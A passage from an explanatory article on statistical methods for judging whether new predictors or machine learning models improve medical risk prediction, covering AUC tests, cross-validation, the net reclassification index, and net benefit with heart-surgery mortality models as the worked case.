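| 0 | 0 | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 17.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.017 | 59.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 90.5% | 35.9% |

The likelihood ratio test, a standard test of whether a predictor improves a regression, produces about the right number of false positives. It detects the strongest marker in nine out of ten samples, while the DeLong test detects it in just over one in three. When the baseline predictor was useless, the DeLong test detected the same marker in 58.1% of samples. The DeLong test therefore tends to lose power as the baseline improves, which is a problem for researchers who follow the advice to use a strong comparator.

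### Was the AUC to blame?

Vickers and colleagues concluded that comparing AUCs "has vastly inferior statistical properties". Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that the AUC itself is not insensitive and that the problem came from misusing one test. When they simulated scores from two finished, equally good models, the DeLong test gave close to 5% false positives. For fitted models, a test of the AUC difference designed for normally distributed markers had about the same power as the likelihood ratio test.

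Seshan and colleagues' own results support this reply. They built a corrected AUC test by shuffling the part of the new marker that the old predictors can't explain, refitting both models each time, and recording how large the statistic became by chance. With 500 patients and the strongest marker, the corrected test was significant in 88% of samples, compared with 91% for the regression test and 39% for the ordinary DeLong test. The two AUC tests used the same AUC difference and differed only in the distribution it was compared with. Seshan and colleagues still saw no reason to prefer the corrected test, because the regression test serves the same purpose and is already in standard software.

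The two groups disagree more about separate test data. Seshan and colleagues call the DeLong test invalid there too, because if the marker is useless, the larger model is the smaller one plus noise, so its true AUC is lower and the hypothesis of equal AUCs is false. In their simulations with separate test data, the test was significant in 2% to 9% of samples. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues answer that the test is meant instead to compare two finished models, including any errors their developers made in estimating the weights.

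Both points are correct, and the choice depends on the question. A hospital choosing between two finished models to install wants to know which one ranks its patients better, and it can use the DeLong test on new patients to find out. A biologist testing whether a protein carries any information about a disease should not rely on the DeLong test, because adding a useful protein can lower a model's AUC if the model weights it badly.

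Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the DeLong test is reliable for fitted models that are not nested, such as one that adds a blood test to the clinical data and another that adds a scan instead. Demler and colleagues report that the test's problem with nested models doesn't arise there. Seshan and colleagues found almost no false positives when both added markers were useless, but 3% to 6% when both were fairly strong. The test seems to go wrong mainly when two fitted models are almost the same, which is most likely when one contains the other.

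### Testing a new predictor in a regression

For nested regressions, the likelihood ratio test is the simplest choice. The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. The test statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood of the larger model − log-likelihood of the smaller model)

The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the rise in log-likelihood when a predictor is added. If the predictor is useless, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples. If adding a marker raises the log-likelihood from −250 to −246, the statistic is 8.0 and P is about 0.005. The Wald test, which divides the marker's weight by its standard error, usually gives a similar result.

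The likelihood can also change when the AUC does not. In the example above, raising the third patient's predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.29 leaves the AUC unchanged but increases the log-likelihood by 0.37, because that patient had the outcome.

Both regression tests have limits. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues found too many false positives in small samples with 16 predictors. The tests are also unavailable for many machine learning methods, and their P values are too small if researchers tried many markers and tested only the best.

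A significant result doesn't show how large the gain is. Demler and colleagues recommend testing the association first and, if it is significant, estimating the AUC gain with a confidence interval. Heller and colleagues found that the ordinary interval (the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) can be too narrow when the gain is small. With a true gain of 0.005 over an AUC of 0.70, this 95% interval contained the true gain in only 86% of simulations. When they instead calculated an interval for the square root of the gain and squared its ends, the result contained the true gain in 96% of simulations.

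For larger gains, the ordinary DeLong interval is often good enough. In *Nonparametric Estimation of the AUC of an Index with Estimated Parameters*, Doyle-Connolly and Michael developed an interval that accounts for the weights being estimated. Among 8,223 people in the Framingham study, it was nearly identical to the DeLong interval for each of the significant risk factors they examined. In simulations where the model was wrong about how the predictors varied and one group was nine times the size of the other, the DeLong interval could be much too narrow, containing the true gain only about 80% of the time. In a second set of such simulations, it was too wide.

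None of these intervals corrects a gain measured on the development data for overfitting.

### Testing a finished AI model

A neural network has no simple likelihood ratio test, but researchers can freeze it, run both it and the clinical model on patients not used to develop either, and compare the AUCs with the DeLong test. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Kidney Failure Prediction Model* (2025) used this test to compare a deep learning model called KFDeep with existing models in four groups of patients. KFDeep had a significantly higher AUC than every comparator in three of the groups. In the fourth, its AUC was higher than those of two regression-based models, but not significantly. KFDeep may have no advantage over those two models in that group, or one too small to detect there. A confidence interval for the gain would show how large an advantage remains plausible.

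If the AI score is meant to supplement the clinical model, researchers can also use the untouched patients to test whether it adds information. They fit a logistic regression with the clinical model's predicted risk, on the log odds scale, as the only predictor, then add the AI score and do a likelihood ratio test. The AI score is a fixed measurement here, like a blood test result, so the network's complexity doesn't affect the test. Estimating a new weight for the clinical risk also prevents the AI score from appearing useful merely because it corrects the clinical model's calibration. Using the DeLong test to compare the clinical risk with this combination would bring back the original problem, because the regressions are nested and fitted to the test patients.

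The bootstrap gives an interval for the gain between fitted models without the DeLong formula. *pROC*, which describes a package for the statistical language R, explains the procedure. The software draws patients at random with replacement, recalculates both AUCs and records the difference, by default 2,000 times. The standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error of the gain, and the middle 95% of them can serve as an interval. Each draw must keep a patient's two predictions together to preserve the correlation between the models.

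Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem of comparing nested models on the data used to develop them. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues cite work by Pepe and colleagues, who tried several bootstrap methods for this comparison and found their performance unsatisfactory.

### Testing under cross-validation

Researchers with few patients often use cross-validation instead of setting some patients aside for testing. This removes most of the optimism from the AUC, but it doesn't make the predictions independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten models share most of their training patients, and each patient used to test one model is also used to train the other nine.

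Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from leading journals that used cross-validation results to test one model against another. In 97% of them, the researchers used a test that ignores the dependence between folds. Zeng and colleagues also simulated pairs of models with equal expected performance. The DeLong test gave a false positive in 21% of comparisons after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds.

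The second figure is so high because repeating cross-validation adds predictions without adding patients. If 30 rounds gave identical predictions and researchers counted each prediction as a separate patient, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. A difference of 0.36 true standard errors would then count as significant, and chance alone produces differences at least that large 72% of the time.

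The DeLong test gives too many false positives under cross-validation, but too few when it compares nested regression models on the data used to develop them. Researchers still use it with cross-validation. *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), which documents software for analysing medical images, describes a case study in which the researchers pooled predictions from ten test folds into one ROC curve and compared models with the DeLong test.

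Garcia, Britton and colleagues used repeated folds more carefully in *Machine-Learning Assessment of the Predictive Value of Inflammatory Biomarkers for Cognitive Impairment* (September 2026). They tested 18 blood markers in 165 older adults in Panama, 96 of whom had cognitive impairment. Adding the protein I-309 to a model with age, sex, education and income raised the AUC from 0.630 to 0.740, and the gain was significant in all 30 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. They tested each round separately rather than counting the rounds as 30 studies, which avoided the worst of the inflation in significance. Their main result, P = 0.0018, came from a single division of the patients that they chose in advance.

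The researchers acknowledge that this P value is only approximate. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, a false positive rate of 21% implies that the standard error was too small by a factor of about 1.6. The same factor here would raise P from 0.0018 to about 0.05, though the factor may well be different in these data. Another reason for caution is that Garcia and colleagues chose I-309 as their main hypothesis partly because an earlier analysis of the same cohort had found it strongly associated with impairment. An AUC gain of 0.110 is large enough to justify testing the protein in other patients, but agreement across 30 rounds mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on how the researchers divided these 165 people.

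A marker can be associated with impairment without improving predictions for held-out patients. TNF-alpha, another inflammatory protein, was higher on average in people with impairment (P = 0.012 in the earlier analysis), but adding it changed the AUC by −0.001. That comparison of averages did not adjust for age or education, so TNF-alpha may only repeat information already in the baseline model. Adding alpha-2-macroglobulin lowered the AUC by 0.023, and the DeLong test was significant in 47% of rounds, so a "significant difference" in such a table can mean that the marker made the model worse.

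Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which repeatedly splits the patients into two random halves and cross-validates within each half. Because the halves share no patients, the disagreement between them shows how much the result varies. However, every model learns from less than half the data, which could disadvantage methods that need many patients. A corrected t-test avoids this by assuming a value for the correlation between folds, but with ten folds its false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of Zeng and colleagues' simulated scenarios. They also stress that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false. Cross-validation can still give a sound estimate of the gain when its P value is wrong.

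### How many patients a comparison needs

Studies often follow a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. That rule, like the formula in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026), is for estimating one AUC. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) point out in *powerROC* that to calculate the sample size for a comparison, researchers need to know how the two models' predictions vary and how closely they agree, as well as the expected AUC gain. The powerROC web tool takes this information from pilot data or the user's assumptions, simulates many studies and counts how often the DeLong test is significant.

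For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gain must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The table uses this multiple and the standard error formula from Grolleau and colleagues to show roughly how much the correlation matters. It assumes finished models with AUCs of about 0.80 and an outcome in 20% of patients.

| True AUC gain | Patients needed, correlation 0.5 | Patients needed, correlation 0.8 | Patients needed, correlation 0.9 |
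|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 960 | 380 | 190 |
| 0.02 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 24,000 | 9,600 | 4,800 |

Detecting an AUC gain half as large takes four times as many patients. The number needed also depends on how strongly the two models' AUCs are correlated. The correlation may well be above 0.9 for two versions of the same regression, but an image network and a clinical score can rank patients very differently, so detecting the same gain between them may take several times as many patients.

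Grolleau and colleagues recommend a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1 for a single AUC, which takes about 470 patients under the assumptions in the table. A study of that size would have roughly a 40% chance of detecting an AUC gain of 0.02 if the correlation were 0.9, and about a 12% chance if it were 0.5.

### Detectable gains and worthwhile gains

With enough patients, almost any difference becomes significant. If two models' AUCs had a correlation of 0.98, a study of 100,000 patients could easily detect a gain of 0.001 under the same assumptions. With that gain, the better model would rank one more pair in a thousand correctly, which is unlikely to justify an expensive scan.

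Heller and colleagues give a less extreme example. Some pancreatic cysts turn into cancer, but removing them is difficult and often harms the patient, and surgeons can't be sure beforehand which ones are dangerous. In 206 candidates for surgery, recent weight loss was a significant predictor of a high-risk cyst after adjusting for three cyst features (P = 0.006). Adding it raised the AUC from 0.794 to 0.813, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.0008 to 0.052). Weight loss very probably carries some information, but the gain in AUC could be negligible or substantial.

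This uncertainty matters more when the predictor is burdensome to measure. Asking about weight loss takes a moment, so even a gain near the bottom of the interval might be acceptable, whereas an invasive test would need stronger evidence. Researchers can make the judgement less arbitrary if they state the smallest gain that would justify the new predictor before the study, and afterwards check whether the whole interval lies above it. To choose that figure, they need to know which treatment decisions would change, and the AUC doesn't show this. Some statisticians, dissatisfied with small AUC gains, proposed other measures, including the net reclassification index.

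## The net reclassification index and the gains it found in noise

The net reclassification index (NRI) measures how often a new model moves patients' predicted risks in the right direction. It grew out of the criticism that the AUC overlooks useful predictors. Cook (2007) argued this in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, using data on 26,901 women followed for about ten years. A model with age, blood pressure and smoking had an AUC of 0.76 for cardiovascular disease. Adding LDL, HDL or total cholesterol raised it only to 0.77, so researchers who judged predictors by AUC alone might have left cholesterol out of heart-risk scores.

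Cook argued that a patient's level of risk matters more than their ranking, because doctors base treatment on the level. A marker that triples estimated risk might move one patient from 1% to 3% and another from 8% to 24%. Under the US guidelines of the time, only the second change would have affected treatment, but both can have the same effect on the AUC.

Cook therefore counted the patients who crossed from one risk category to another. A reclassification table shows these moves, with the old model's categories in rows and the new model's in columns. Adding HDL cholesterol to a model that already included total cholesterol moved 1,920 women to a different category. For all but six, the new category was closer to the disease rate later observed among women who made the same move. When Cook added a random number instead, fewer than 1% of the women in each category moved, and only about half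 of those moves were improvements.

### From tables to an index

Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, thought this check was too generous. Suppose a new model moves 100 people from the 10–20% category to the one above 20%, and 25 of them have a heart attack. The rate fits the new category, but the other 75 people were better placed in the old one. Pencina and colleagues' solution was to look separately at patients with the outcome, who should move up, and patients without it, who should move down:

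NRI = [P(up | outcome) − P(down | outcome)] − [P(up | no outcome) − P(down | no outcome)]

Here P(up | outcome) is the share of patients with the outcome who move to a higher category, and the other terms are defined the same way.

They tested the addition of HDL cholesterol in 3,264 people from the Framingham study, using risk categories of under 6%, 6–20% and over 20%. Of the 183 people who had a coronary event, 29 moved to a higher category and 7 to a lower one, a net share of 0.120. Among the other 3,081, 173 moved up and 174 moved down. The NRI was 0.121 (P < 0.001), while the AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.774 (P = 0.09). The P values differ partly because the one for the AUC came from a DeLong test, which is conservative for nested models. HDL cholesterol was highly significant in the regression.

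Pencina and colleagues also proposed the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), which uses the size of each change and needs no categories:

IDI = rise in average predicted risk among patients with the outcome − rise among patients without it

The IDI for HDL cholesterol was 0.009. A 2011 follow-up, *Extensions of net reclassification improvement calculations to measure usefulness of new biomarkers*, examined a category-free NRI, which counts any increase in predicted risk as a move up and any decrease as a move down.

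The seven-patient example used to introduce the AUC shows how the measures differ. Three patients had the outcome. The new model changed the prediction for only one of the seven, a patient who had the outcome and whose earlier prediction was 0.20.

| New prediction for that patient | AUC gain | Category-free NRI | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

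The category-free NRI counts a rise of one percentage point in predicted risk as much as a rise of fifteen. It also doesn't show how strong the baseline is. The independent marker in the Framingham calculations raised the AUC by 0.138 when added to a useless baseline and by 0.008 when added to one with an AUC of 0.90, but its category-free NRI was 0.39 in both cases. A researcher who found an AUC gain of 0.008 could instead report an NRI of 0.39 for the same marker in the same patients.

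### Why the NRI is not a percentage of patients

Suppose a new model changes the categories of 1,000 patients as follows:

| Patients | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Net share moving the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the outcome | 100 | 20 | 10 | (20 − 10) / 100 = 0.10 |
| Without the outcome | 900 | 90 | 45 | (45 − 90) / 900 = −0.05 |

The NRI is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The new model moved 165 patients to a different risk category, 65 in the right direction and 100 in the wrong one, a net loss of 35 patients, or 3.5% of the total. The NRI is still positive because it adds the net proportions for patients with and without the outcome, which have different denominators, so each patient with the outcome counts as much as nine without it. The NRI can range from −2 to 2, and a value of 0.05 does not mean that the model reclassified 5% of patients correctly.

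The new model may still be preferable if missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. But the weight of nine comes only from how common the outcome is, not from how harmful each error is. Reporting the two parts separately, as 0.10 and −0.05, lets readers apply their own weights.

Real studies show the same problem. *Comparing Two Risk Models* (Kerr, 2017), a set of teaching slides, reanalyses the data that Polonsky and colleagues used to test the coronary calcium score. With a single cut-off at 10%, the NRI was 0.164, the sum of 0.191 for people who had coronary events and −0.027 for those who did not. Adding the calcium score put 40 more of the 209 people with events in the high-risk group, and 156 more of the 5,669 people without events.

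With three or more categories, the index also counts a move from low to high risk the same as a move from low to medium, even if only the first would lead to drug treatment.

### A positive result from four useless markers

In *Net Reclassification Index*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013) tested the NRI on markers they knew to be worthless. They simulated a population of 10,000 people, each with a baseline risk score, one useful marker and four markers unrelated to the outcome. They fitted three logistic regressions to a random sample of 419 people: one with the baseline score alone, one that added the useful marker and one that added the four useless ones. They tested all three on the remaining 9,581 people.

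| Measure in the test data | Useful marker added | Four useless markers added |
|---|---|---|
| AUC gain | 0.034 | −0.012 |
| Category-free NRI | 0.690 | 0.129 |
| NRI with one cut-off, at 1% risk | 0.065 | 0.023 |

All six results had P values below 0.001. The AUC correctly fell when the useless markers were added, but both versions of the NRI rose. When Pepe and colleagues repeated the exercise 100 times with new random draws, the category-free NRI was significantly positive in 62 repeats and the version with a cut-off in 82. The AUC gain was never significantly positive.

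The false gains therefore appeared even in a separate test set of more than 9,000 patients. The problem is worse when the development sample is small and researchers try several markers.

### How exaggerated predictions raise the index

In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) attribute the false gains to miscalibration. A model fitted to few patients gives useless markers some weight, so it predicts too high a risk for some new patients and too low a risk for others.

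The statistician Thomas Lumley's blog post *Net Reclassification Index* (2015) gives a simpler example that needs no new marker. With invented numbers, suppose an old model correctly gives 200 patients a risk of 30% and 800 a risk of 5%, so 60 of the first group and 40 of the second have the outcome. A new model uses the same information but gives the two groups risks that are too extreme, 40% and 2%.

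| Measure | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.083 | Slightly worse |
| Category-free NRI | – | – | +0.89 |
| IDI | – | – | +0.06 |

Predicted risk rises for 60 of the 100 patients with the outcome and falls for 40, which adds 0.20 to the NRI. Among the 900 without it, predicted risk falls for 760 and rises for 140, which adds 0.69. Both new measures show an improvement, even though the new model is strictly worse.

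A little algebra shows why. Let π be the share of all patients who have the outcome and *p* one patient's true risk. Moving that patient up changes the expected NRI by an amount proportional to

*p* / π − (1 − *p*) / (1 − π) = (*p* − π) / (π(1 − π))

Raising a patient's predicted risk increases the NRI on average whenever the patient's actual risk is above the population average, even if the old prediction was exactly right. Anyone can therefore raise the NRI by nudging above-average predictions up and below-average ones down.

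Useless markers have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Lumley explains that in a logistic regression, noise shifts the log odds up and down symmetrically, but probabilities can't fall below zero. At low risks, many small falls therefore balance a few larger rises, and most patients move down. Closer to 50%, rises and falls are more even. If the noise in the example above had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log odds scale, about 41% of the patients at 5% risk and 46% of those at 30% would move up. Patients with the outcome are more often in the 30% group, so the NRI would be about 0.04 even though the marker carries no information.

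Lumley presents this as a somewhat different explanation from miscalibration, because the new predictions are still right on average at each level of the old risk. But the two explanations seem compatible. If noise moves a patient's predicted risk from 30% to 40%, the patient's actual risk is still 30%, so the new predictions are too extreme.

### Proper measures

A performance measure is proper if no model can be expected to score better on it than the true probabilities. The Brier score is proper. If a patient's true risk is *p* and the model predicts *q*, the expected squared error is

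*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The AUC also passes, in a weaker sense. Exaggerated predictions can leave it unchanged, as in the example, but they can't raise it above the value for the true risks.

Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers*, argue that the NRI and IDI lack this protection, so a poorly calibrated model can appear better than even the true model. In one test, they grew two decision trees from the same data, a modest one and a "greedy" one more prone to overfitting. On new data, the modest tree had the better Brier score, but the NRI favoured the greedy one (described in Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*).

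*A Modified Net Reclassification Improvement Statistic* (Heller, 2022) proposes an index that compares each patient's outcome with the old model's prediction, whereas the original in effect compares it with the average rate π. Raising a patient's predicted risk therefore improves the modified index only if the old prediction was too low. For logistic regression, the modified index is proportional to the average absolute difference between the two models' predicted risks.

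Heller also examined the significance test usually reported with the category-free NRI. When the new marker was useless, the test was significant in 7.9% of simulated samples of 200 patients and 12.9% of samples of 500, instead of the intended 5%. Using separate test data barely reduced these false positives. In 418 men with advanced prostate cancer, adding testosterone level to a model of two-year survival gave P = 0.046 with the usual test and P = 0.49 with a corrected test. Testosterone changed the predicted risks by only about 2 percentage points on average. Circulating tumour cells changed them by nearly 10 points and were clearly significant on the corrected test.

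A measure can be proper without being clinically relevant. Assel and colleagues imagine a fatal but easily treated disease that 20% of patients have. In their example, the Brier score ranks a test that misses half the cases above one that misses 5%, because the second raises more false alarms. Heller likewise recommends the repaired index only for developing models, because the index does not account for what doctors would do with the result.

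### Where the index may still be useful

*Statistical methods for assessment of added usefulness of new biomarkers*, a 2010 review, defends the index as a simple yet informative summary of a reclassification table. Pencina and colleagues were more cautious from the start than many who adopted their index. They wanted the AUC gain to remain the first criterion, told researchers to check calibration as well, and warned that the NRI depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of categories.

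By 2018 Cook had narrowed the recommendation. Researchers should first test the marker in the regression and check the calibration of both models. They may then use the category version of the index if established clinical cut-offs exist, and the IDI if both models are well calibrated. The category-free version of the index may mislead.

Moves between established risk categories are more meaningful, because crossing a cut-off can change treatment. With a single cut-off, the two parts of the NRI are the changes in sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags) and specificity (the share without it whom the model does not flag). Kerr sees no reason to give these familiar quantities new names.

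However, categories alone do not prevent false gains. In Pepe and colleagues' simulation, the version with a cut-off produced them more often than the category-free one. About 10% of the simulated population had the outcome, so by the algebra above, reclassifying a patient whose true risk is 3% as below the 1% cut-off raises the expected NRI, even though a doctor who treats everyone above 1% should treat that patient.

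Other statisticians reject the index. Pepe and colleagues recommend avoiding it, and *Net Reclassification Index Statistics Do Not Help Assess New Risk Models*, a review for researchers who study imaging and other new risk factors, calls such statistics "unhelpful (at best) and misleading (at worst)". Researchers still use the index. Kerr reported about 3,000 citations of the 2008 paper by 2017, and Heller counted more than 800 in PubMed from 2019 to 2021. Nobody seems to have published a count of its use in the AI papers of 2025 and 2026.

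Medical papers still report the category-free net reclassification index. *Quantifying the utility of type 2 diabetes polygenic risk score* reports it alongside the AUC gain, on the grounds that the gain depends on the baseline model and does not fully reflect how well a marker reclassifies individuals. The gain does depend on the baseline model, but that is useful to a clinic that already has a good model and wants to know how much better a new one would be.

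## Heart surgery: what a gain of 0.017 means for decisions

Before heart surgery, doctors estimate the patient's chance of dying from the operation. They quote this estimate when they ask for consent, and it can determine whether a borderline patient has open surgery, a less invasive procedure or drugs alone. Health services also use it to compare hospitals whose patients are not equally ill. EuroSCORE II, one of the most widely used tools, is a logistic regression with 18 predictors, including age, kidney function and the urgency of the operation. Its developers built it on data from more than 22,000 patients in 43 countries, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026).

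Two studies from the same group in Bristol tested whether machine learning predicts these deaths better, and they found very different gains. *Machine learning improves mortality risk prediction after cardiac surgery* (Benedetto, Dimagli and colleagues, 2020) pooled 15 studies and reported an AUC of 0.88 for machine learning and 0.81 for logistic regression, a gain of 0.07. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* (Sinha, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 227,087 British adults, of whom 6,258 (2.76%) died. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, had an AUC of 0.834, about 0.017 higher than EuroSCORE II's 0.817 to 0.818.

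### Why the pooled gain was so much larger

Benedetto and colleagues measured the gain from machine learning over regressions fitted to each study's own data, whereas the 0.017 is a gain over a published score used unchanged. Sinha and colleagues also refitted that score to operations between 2012 and 2016, gave the machine learning methods the same 18 predictors, and tested everything on operations from January 2017 to March 2019.

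| Model | AUC | Average calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II, unchanged | 0.818 | 0.52 |
| Refitted logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.23 |
| Neural network | 0.820 | 0.19 |
| Weighted support vector machine | 0.823 | 20.35 |
| Random forest | 0.834 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | 0.834 | 0.39 |

XGBoost's AUC was 0.012 higher than the refitted regression's, so roughly a quarter of its gain over EuroSCORE II came from new weights and the rest from the algorithm. This like-for-like UK gain of 0.012 is about a sixth of the pooled gain of 0.07.

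Part of the pooled gain comes from selecting the best-performing models. If a study had tried several machine learning models, Benedetto and colleagues compared the best one with a single regression. When they pooled each type of algorithm separately, none was significantly better than regression.

Many of the test sets were also small. In eight of the 15 studies, 22 or fewer test patients died. The median AUC gain was 0.09 in those eight and 0.02 in the other seven. The largest study, by Lippman and colleagues, had 1,374 deaths among 40,126 test patients, and both methods had an AUC of 0.76. One of the seven larger studies reported a big gain, from an AUC of 0.84 to 0.98, but did not describe its validation method.

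The pooled estimates are close to the simple averages of the 15 results, so a study with eight deaths counted about as much as one with more than a thousand. If we weight each study's gain by its number of test deaths, the average falls from 0.07 to 0.027. Also leaving out the study with no stated validation method lowers it to 0.012, the same as in the UK data. The match is partly luck, because nearly two thirds of the remaining deaths come from Lippman and colleagues' study. But the two Bristol studies no longer seem to conflict.

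Later evidence also suggests a small gain. *Machine learning to predict adverse outcomes after cardiac surgery* (2022), another meta-analysis, reports pooled AUCs of 0.82 for machine learning, 0.80 for regression and 0.78 for established scores in predicting death within 30 days. Machine learning had no significant advantage over regression.

The UK gain is probably real, but the estimate is less precise than the paper implies. The printed 95% confidence interval for XGBoost's AUC runs from 0.834 to 0.834. With about 68,000 test patients and perhaps 1,900 deaths, the standard error of a single AUC should be about 0.006, so the interval should be roughly 0.02 wide. If the correlation between the models' AUCs is 0.9, the gain over EuroSCORE II is about 0.016 plus or minus 0.005. The gain of 0.004 from refitting could easily be due to chance.

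### Equal AUC gains with different consequences

A gain of this size may or may not matter to patients, because the AUC gives every change in ranking equal weight. Suppose 280 of 10,000 heart patients would die after surgery, and a surgeon reconsiders operating when the risk is 25% or more. These patients form about 2.7 million pairs of one who dies and one who survives, so an AUC gain of 0.016 puts about 43,500 more pairs in the right order.

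One new model could achieve this gain by raising the predicted risk from 0.5% to 2% for 20 patients who die, so that each passes about 2,180 survivors. The surgeon would still operate on all 20. Another model could achieve the same AUC gain by raising the predicted risk from the bottom of the range to above 25% for just five patients who die, so that each passes about 8,700 survivors. The surgeon would then reconsider operating on those five.

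In effect, the AUC averages a model's performance over every possible cut-off, including many that no doctor would use. More than half of the area under the curve comes from cut-offs that would label over half the survivors as high risk. In the UK data, most patients had a predicted risk below 10%, so many of the pairs that XGBoost ranked correctly were probably two patients whom any surgeon would have operated on.

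The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual death rates. The weighted support vector machine, which finds a boundary between patients who die and patients who survive, had a slightly higher AUC than EuroSCORE II. But its predicted risks were wrong by 20 percentage points on average, although fewer than 3% of patients died. A surgeon who used its predictions without adjusting them would alarm many low-risk patients by overstating their risk of death.

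EuroSCORE II's calibration error of 0.52 points is much smaller than that, but it is nearly a fifth of the average risk, and the score overestimated risk in every decile of patients. Sinha and colleagues report in their abstract that the newer models did not significantly improve calibration, but they state in their results that every model except the support vector machine was better calibrated than EuroSCORE II. The figures in the table fit the second statement. They also show that refitting the regression improved calibration more than switching to XGBoost did, although refitting hardly changed the AUC.

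Finally, the AUC does not reflect how harmful each kind of error is. Surgeons can refuse an operation to someone who would have survived it or operate on someone who then dies, and the relative harm of these errors depends on the disease and the alternatives. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to make a model "useful", and the same reasoning applies to gains in AUC.

### Net benefit

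Net benefit starts from the decision that a model is meant to support. Suppose a doctor acts when the predicted risk is at or above a decision threshold *t*. Acting on a patient who has the outcome brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a patient who does not have it causes a harm *H*. At a risk of exactly *t*, the doctor should be indifferent between acting and not acting:

*t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *H*, and therefore *H* / *B* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

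A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% is therefore treating a false alarm as one ninth as harmful as a correct action is beneficial. Net benefit applies that weight to the numbers of true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) among *n* patients:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Doctors can use its estimate of cancer risk to choose between advanced surgery for cancer and a more conservative operation. A threshold of 10% is often recommended. Of the 894 women in the test data, 434 had cancer. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of them and missed 20. It also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours.

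| Strategy | Calculation at *t* = 0.10 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Use ADNEX | 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 | 0.443 |
| Treat all as high risk | 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 | 0.428 |
| Treat none as high risk | 0 | 0 |

ADNEX does better than either simple strategy, but only by 0.015 over giving every woman advanced surgery. The margin is this small despite an AUC of 0.91 because nearly half the women had cancer and a missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary advanced operations, which makes treating everyone a fairly sensible policy.

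Net benefit also depends on calibration. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but cut the net benefit from 0.443 to zero, because no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and plots net benefit against *t*, with a line for each model and each simple strategy. In the ADNEX data, the line for treating everyone falls from 0.458 at a threshold of 5% to 0.142 at 40%, because false alarms count for more as the threshold rises. It reaches zero at 49%, the share of women with cancer. At any threshold, the strategy with the highest line is best. ADNEX's line was the highest from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians from several countries had considered reasonable.

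### The test trade-off

The inverse of a difference in net benefit is the number of patients assessed for each net gain of one correctly treated cancer. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours that surgery but misses 20 cancers. If sparing nine women is worth as much as correctly treating one cancer, sparing 296 is worth about 33 cancers correctly treated. Subtracting the 20 missed cancers leaves a net gain equivalent to about 13 correctly treated cancers in 894 women, or one for every 69 assessed.

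This is the test trade-off, the measure that Tang and colleagues applied to their urine tests for prostate cancer:

test trade-off = 1 / (net benefit of the model − net benefit of the alternative)

ADNEX requires assessing about 69 women (1/0.0144) for each extra net true positive. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how expensive or invasive the assessment is.

The same change in a model's classifications can be good or bad depending on the threshold. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, a new model flags 10 more with the outcome and 45 more without it than the old model does. These are the same net movements as in the example that gave a net reclassification index of 0.05.

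| Decision threshold | Weight of a false alarm | Change in net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1/9 | 0.010 − 0.045/9 = +0.005 |
| 0.18 | 2/9 | 0.010 − 0.045 × 2/9 = 0 |
| 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.010 − 0.045/4 = about −0.001 |

For a doctor who acts at a predicted risk of 10%, the new model is worth using if one more net true positive justifies assessing 200 patients. For a doctor who acts at 20%, the old model is slightly better. The table keeps the numbers of flagged patients fixed to isolate the effect of the weights. In practice, changing the threshold would also change which patients each model flags.

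### The net benefit of the heart surgery models

Sinha and colleagues reported net benefit at a threshold of 25%. The outcome is death, so a true positive is a patient who was flagged as too risky for surgery and died after it. Flagging nobody, which means operating on everyone, has a net benefit of zero.

| Model | Net benefit at *t* = 0.25 | Equivalent number of deaths flagged per 10,000 patients, with no false alarms |
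|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II, unchanged | 0.00140 | 14 |
| Refitted logistic regression | 0.00154 | 15 |
| XGBoost | 0.00217 | 22 |

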